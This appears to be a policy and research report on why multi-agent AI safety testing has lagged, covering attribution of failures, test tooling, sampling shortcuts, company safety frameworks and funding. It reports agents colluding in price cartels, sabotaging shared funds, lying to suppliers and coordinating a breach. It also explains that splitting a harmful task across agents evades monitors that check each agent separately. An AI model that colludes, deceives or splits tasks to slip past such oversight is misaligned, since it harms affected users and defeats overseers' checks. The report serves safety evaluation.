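Part of the difficulty is deciding which agent is responsible for a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest step after which no continuation of the run could succeed, and holds the agent that acted at that step responsible. Suppose a researcher agent reports a wrong figure at step 3, a checker approves it at step 6 and a writer publishes it at step 8. The run could still succeed after step 3, because the checker might catch the mistake. If no agent checks the figure again after step 6, the checker is responsible under this definition, but a developer deciding which agent to improve might reasonably disagree, because the researcher made the error.

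Applying the definition also takes a lot of computation. The record of a failed run contains only one continuation from each step, so checking that all others would have failed means returning to each step and rerunning the rest many times.

One simple way to find which agent is responsible for a team's result is to replace one agent and see whether the result changes. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) argues that this could identify the role that holds a team back, which a single team score cannot do. The method fails when agents duplicate one another. If two agents both know the decisive fact, replacing either one leaves the result unchanged, so neither appears to have contributed. Collusion may have no single culprit, since a cartel needs at least two members. Andon Labs handles this in its reports by stating who proposed an agreement, who accepted it and who broke it.

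### Agents that leave their roles

Some tests need an agent to behave badly from start to finish, and models do not always keep this up. Researchers met this problem when measuring how much sabotage voting systems can withstand. They had ten agents decide how to invest shared funds over 30 rounds, by voting directly, electing representatives or delegating votes to agents who had performed well. They told between 0% and 90% of the agents to shrink the funds while appearing reasonable. These saboteurs drifted towards cooperation, and the voting systems broke down only when nearly everyone was a saboteur.

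The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how robust the voting systems are. If half the saboteurs in a group have given up by round 15, a group labelled "40% saboteurs" has only 20% left. The drift is also a reason to doubt reassuring results from other tests that instruct agents to attack or collude.

Testers can script the hostile agent, as Anthropic did for its lying scouts, which keeps its behavior from drifting but also prevents it from adapting. Melting Pot instead trained bots to have particular habits, which works for video games but requires a new round of training for each habit. Repeating the instructions before each decision takes less work, although frequent reminders to play a villain may make the agent more likely to realize it is being tested. With any of these methods, testers can count the hostile acts in every round and report results against the sabotage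 that occurred rather than the sabotage they ordered.

### Shared software

Researchers who test single agents can reuse existing software for much of their work. *READY or Not* (2026) describes three shared systems. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, gives testers a standard way to define tasks, connect agents to tools, run code in isolation, score the results and keep logs. Harbor packages each test with its computing environment and a script that checks the result. AgentBeats runs and compares agents under a common protocol.

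The software for a multi-agent test also has to decide who acts when, deliver messages and keep a separate record of what each agent saw and did. For the original Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson wrote their own extension to Inspect so that the main agent could give instructions to a second agent, which stocked the machine and collected the cash. They published the extension for others to use.

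Papers disagree about how well Inspect supports multiple agents. *MASEval* (March 2026) states that Inspect's basic design does not include a concept of several cooperating agents, and that no existing library could test groups of agents built in different frameworks while tracing each agent separately, a gap it aims to fill. *ORBIT* (September 2026), a framework that extends Inspect, says Inspect has tools for combining several agents. Inspect may have improved in between, or the papers may be describing different things, since a program can run several agents together without keeping a full record of each.

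ORBIT adds catalogues of attacks and defences, schedules for the agents' turns, measures of security and ready-made scenarios. Its comparison with alternatives shows how specialised they are. In Terrarium, agents can communicate only through a shared board. MASTER tests six fixed arrangements of agents against three defences, and Concordia is built for social scenes. A tester who wanted agents to negotiate in conversation and then edit the same code would probably have to combine two systems. Still, MASEval and ORBIT both appeared in 2026, and limited software is the obstacle that more engineering can most easily remove.

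### Shortcuts

Testers can avoid most of the line-ups if they accept some blind spots:

| Shortcut | Line-ups for ten models in four seats | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model in every seat | 10 | Anything that happens only between different models |
| Each model joins the same three partners | 10 for each set of partners | Behaviour with other partners |
| Change one seat at a time, starting from one line-up | 37 of 10,000, if the seats differ | Effects that require two changes at once |
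| Random sample | 100, for example | Failures that only a few line-ups produce |

Testers most often use copies of the tested model as its partners, as most of Anthropic's group experiments did. Fixed partners, such as Melting Pot's held-out bots, allow fair comparisons between models, but only if the partners stay the same. This is hard to guarantee when a company runs the partner models on its own servers. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek, the runs with and without conversation used two different model names offered by the provider, and nobody recorded the exact versions. The difference in results may partly reflect a change of model. Testers can avoid this problem by using partners with downloadable weights.

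A random sample of 100 line-ups gives every model about 40 appearances, which is enough for a reasonable average but much less useful for finding rare dangers. If seven of the 715 possible line-ups produce a cartel, a sample of 100 misses all seven about 35% of the time.

Testers can also let a program choose the next test based on the results so far. Lanctot and colleagues compared methods that pick a task and two agents in every round and then update a ranking. When the tasks ranked the agents very differently, errors fell faster if the chosen tasks represented the various rankings in proportion. However, the agents do not interact. Each gets its own score on the task, so the method would have to be extended to choose whole line-ups. MALBO does search among line-ups, for teams that combine good results with low cost, and such a search does not need to test many bad teams. A safety tester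 could instead search for the line-up that does the most harm. This would show that a failure is possible, but line-ups in general would fail far less often than those the search tried.

Real deployments are hard to repeat, even when there is only one combination of agents to test. AI Engineer's *Vending-Bench* (2026), a talk by Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson, describes a radio station run by Gemini. A listener requested a song strongly associated with Nazi marches, and the agent played it. Andon Labs could not run hundreds of identical stations to learn how often this would happen, so it copied the station's history up to the request and simulated what came next 25 times for each model. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials, Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in none.

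Petersson reports that agents with a real history show fewer signs of suspecting a simulation, especially in the first few turns. The same technique could work for groups, for example by copying a market just before a cartel formed and continuing it with different models as the agents. But the 25 trials all start from the same history, so they estimate how often a model makes one choice in one situation. Estimating how often agents get into such a situation would still take many separate histories.

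## Institutional reasons for slow growth

The cost of testing every combination of agents cannot explain why developers and governments run so few small group tests, since tests such as Anthropic's three-agent conflict experiment are affordable. Other explanations are that company safety policies do not call for such tests, nobody is responsible for what happens between different companies' agents, funding and prestige go to other work, and until recently agents were too weak to be worth testing in groups.

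### Safety policies built around one model

Large AI developers publish policies that name dangerous abilities and describe the precautions each ability calls for. METR proposed the idea in 2023 and later counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. To follow its policy, a company has to test whether its models have reached the ability levels that call for precautions.

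The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds, covering help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by misaligned systems that have wide access, and automated research. Each describes "AI systems" with some ability or role. The plural could include groups, but the policy has no threshold or test for agents acting together.

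The policy names hardly any tests of any kind, so that omission is less significant than it looks. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, reasoning that they may miss new risks. It now argues its case in a Risk Report every three to six months. The August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about sabotage risk mainly on claims about models, such as that they are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.

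Anderson finds that report generally thoughtful and its view of present risk broadly reasonable, but he thinks it underestimates the chance that many copies of a model will go wrong together. Evidence that a model has no hidden goal that it pursues across tasks is more reassuring about a long-planned conspiracy than about thousands of copies working in the same code repository, which might all react badly to the same piece of text. Anderson expects more of Anthropic's arguments to fail as developers train agents in groups.

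Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, stealth and AI research. It defines its most serious thresholds as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm. If a model reaches none of the thresholds, the company deems its risk acceptable. A model that falls just short on cyberattacks would pass, even if ten copies sharing their discoveries could do what one could not. Testers could still catch this by testing several cooperating copies. The framework calls for suitable scaffolding and computing power, and such copies could count as scaffolding, but it leaves that decision to the testers.

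Google DeepMind does recognise groups of models at one point in the framework, where it expects faster AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It therefore argues against the costliest security for a model that speeds up AI research, since a thief who stole only the model would gain less. The same reasoning also supports testing the whole system.

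OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. None concerns interaction between agents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, gives two separate reasons for stronger safeguards. One is the Hugging Face breach, which involved a group of agents and alarmed OpenAI enough to change its plans. The other is early evidence that a single model, Astra, may have reached the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which applied to the model rather than the group.

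### Thresholds that would notice a group

The thresholds for automated research are an exception because they partly measure results. Anthropic counts its own as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. For example, if developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 9 times. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times.

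A company that measures its pace of research could detect a very productive group of agents without ever testing a group, because the measure includes whatever agents achieve together. But this works only after the group has had its effect, and it cannot reveal collusion or conflict, which might leave the pace unchanged or slow it down.

### Do the policies hold testing back?

The absence of thresholds is documented, but its effect on testing is harder to establish. Anthropic ran its pricing game, conflict experiment and team tests although no threshold required them. Still, the company believes that written goals direct effort. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals as a "forcing function" to get many departments working together, and it credits its scaling policy with having done this in the past. If Anthropic is right, subjects left out of such documents get less effort.

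On 19 October 2026, none of the goals in Anthropic's roadmap concerned testing groups of agents. The company had just revised the list, adding goals for the physical security of its data centres and for two policy proposals. A month before that date, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

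Two of Anthropic's goals could help catch a swarm through monitoring rather than testing. The company plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for trouble, and to automate investigations of attacks spread over many users. Anderson says that, as far as he knows, all current monitoring methods examine each agent's record separately. He cites work by Makins and others showing that this fails when an attacker splits a harmful task among several agents. Central records would at least let a monitor read the pieces together. However, a test could find problems earlier, before the agents are at work.

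### Between one company's agents and another's

When agents from two companies cause harm together, each company may be able to show that its own model passed every test. Anthropic's policy has this gap even though it considers the whole industry. In February 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, because the danger to society depends on every developer. Yet the recommendations ask each developer to argue that its own systems are safe. If Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must compare its models and precautions with those of its competitors, but it does not have to examine what the companies' agents might do to one another.

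The European Union has gone further on paper with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) call it the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks that come from agents interacting, and add that providers must reduce these risks throughout a system's life. Both work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which promotes research on this problem, so they may give a brief acknowledgement more weight than others would.

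The Code places duties on each provider individually. A provider may have to consider how its model behaves towards other agents, but this does not oblige anyone to test two providers' models together. The Code has had some influence. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law. But the Code has had little visible effect on published tests. A year after Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz wrote, Anderson found almost no evaluations of groups in system cards. Companies may have given regulators results that they did not publish.

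Government institutes have mostly done preparatory work. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz reported in August 2025 that AI safety institutes were starting to develop methods for evaluating interactions between agents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents, which lists "Multi-Agent Stability" among its ten principles, as one of three under testing and deployment. This puts the subject on the agenda of governments and of the industry, whose Frontier Model Forum had a representative on the steering committee, but the principle does not supply tasks, partners or a way of scoring. The UK institute's most important finding about groups of agents, the contact between copies of Mythos 5, came from a test of cybersecurity.

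Andon Labs, a start-up, has run such tests without an official mandate. It cannot make developers act on the results, although Anthropic did remove some of Opus 4.8's training in response to misconduct in the Arena. The lack of an official body may therefore have limited how much testing takes place and who pays attention to it. This is an inference from who has run the tests so far, as no study has measured the effect.

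Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz compare agents to ships, which broadcast their position, speed and ownership. They propose unique identifiers for AI systems, model registries and central reporting of incidents. Incident reports would also help testers, who now have to guess which encounters between strangers' agents are worth simulating.

### Who gains from a test

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* notes that most groups of agents today are teams run by a single owner. That owner loses time and money if the team miscoordinates, so the developer has a commercial reason to find the fault. An owner also loses if a stranger's agent cheats theirs, as fraudulent suppliers cheated Opus 4.8. A price cartel creates a different incentive because it can make money for the agent's owner while other companies' customers pay for it.

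If this reasoning is right, developers will test teamwork most, resistance to exploitation next and collusion least. The system cards fit this prediction, since their recent group tests are all team tasks. But the cards would look the same if developers left out collusion only because it is harder to test for. If every developer had an easy-to-run, ready-made test for collusion and still left it out of their cards, incentives would be the better explanation.

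The use of benchmarks to rank models also favors single-agent tests, though this is a smaller factor. A single-agent benchmark gives each model one score that a company can print in an announcement. A multi-agent benchmark could do the same if every developer used the same partner agents, but no agreed set exists.

Funders of this research think commercial motives are not enough. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* predicts that market forces will solve some problems and that others will "fall through the gaps". The foundation exists to fill such gaps, and the call offers no measurements to support the prediction. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) is more useful evidence because it describes the company's own past. It states that for a decade the focus was on making "individual AI models" more capable, helpful and safe.

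### What the funding can buy

Google DeepMind announced the joint call on 11 June 2026 with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org. It offers up to $10 million to researchers worldwide. Grants are worth up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, depending on the tier, according to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*. The full $10 million would fund ten projects at the higher maximum or 33 at the lower one.

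Testing every line-up of ten models in a long four-seat market would cost about $358,000 before salaries, more than a $300,000 grant. The entire fund would cover about 28 such experiments. Besides testing, the funding call also supports work on trustworthy interaction between agents and on monitoring and controlling large networks of them.

Outside researchers will therefore have to rely on small samples of line-ups or short games, while a developer can run a thousand agents on its own models. The amount offered in this one call does not show that a shortage of money slowed the field, which would take yearly totals for both kinds of testing to establish. Applications closed on 8 August, three days after OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, so funders had noticed the gap before the public learned of the summer's incidents.

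Incentives can also change quickly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices because recruits and sometimes customers prefer them. For example, Anthropic committed in September to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Business Today's *AI safety warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. A test of how agents treat strangers could spread in this way if a leading company published one with each release. However, this process favours practices that outsiders can easily see and compare, and they cannot yet do so with tests of groups of agents.

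### Were agents too weak to test?

One explanation for the slow growth is that testing incompetent agents together mostly reveals their incompetence. This explanation has better evidence than the others. GPT-3.5 agents could not keep a simulated lake alive for a year, and the CAMEL system resisted attacks largely because it was incompetent. The Cooperative AI Foundation considers it inherently hard to study risks that have not yet appeared and that depend on traits current models lack. It adds that the tendencies of today's models come mainly from training them to be helpful and harmless, and probably reveal little about agents trained for other purposes.

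The foundation wants researchers to track how agents' separate properties change as agents become more goal-directed and harder to exploit. This requires early measurements, so the foundation does not conclude that testers should have waited. When Piatti and colleagues' experiments came out in 2024, they revealed little about future agents. They became more valuable in 2026, when comparison with Rehm's runs showed that the way groups fail had changed.

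By 2026, the argument that agents were too weak to justify multi-agent evaluation had become much less convincing. Anthropic still describes true multi-agent systems as "in their infancy". It says agents work well together when one can treat another as a tool, with clear requests and replies, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals. Anthropic does not see this as a reason to wait. It expects far more contact between agents soon, and thinks they may come to interact with one another more often than people do before anyone understands how to make this go well. The agents in the Hugging Face breach were already capable enough to coordinate an attack on a real company.

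### The case for testing single agents first

Slow growth may also have been a sensible choice. Single-agent tests are cheaper, easier to repeat and good at finding faults that a model has whether it works alone or in a group. Suppose groups can fail in 100 ways, and 80 of these also appear when an agent works alone. Single-agent tests that catch 90% of those 80 will find 72 problems. A developer with a limited budget would be right to start with single-agent tests.

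Several results suggest that some failures seen in multi-agent settings don't depend on having more than one agent. In Cemri and colleagues' study, only about a third of the failures clearly needed a second agent. Models in Vending-Bench lied to suppliers even when they had no rivals. The Hugging Face breach partly fits, since the agents may have been misbehaving before they made contact. Anderson accepts that a test of one agent might in theory have drawn out the same behaviour.

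He also explains that such a test would have missed the effect of agents using methods that others had posted, which may have let some succeed where they would have failed alone. A test of one agent also cannot show how a swarm's goals and methods will change as it grows. In the example of the 100 failures, better single-agent tests could raise the total from 72 to 80 at most.

Nobody knows what proportion of problems single-agent tests catch. The claim that they caught most problems is based only on the problems researchers looked for, and researchers seldom looked for problems that only arise in a group. Evidence from security is also thin, since Yang and colleagues found that few evaluations compared a group of agents with a single agent.

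Developers' choice to test agents individually was easier to defend before November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that hackers had split among Claude agents. The attack worked because it was spread over a group, so checking whether one agent refuses a harmful request would not have exposed the plan.

### Assessors inside the companies

Developers have since begun to let outsiders examine their work from inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. In November OpenAI made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a set range of work. Amodei wants laws to require such evaluators. METR has relevant experience from investigating the Hugging Face breach.

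Whether the assessors will study groups of agents depends on how the companies define the job. Under Amodei's plan, according to CBS News, assessors would verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments. If they check only that, groups will rarely come up, because the commitments rarely mention them and set no threshold for them. Business Today reports that the plan would also let reviewers publish significant findings about risks and incidents, without the company suppressing unfavourable ones. An assessor who noticed that supposedly separate agents were in contact could report it under that rule, but would need time and permission to look for such contact.

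In its roadmap, Anthropic promises a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. It could ask for evaluators to have access to the records of many agents at once. They need this to study a group, because each agent's records can look harmless on their own.
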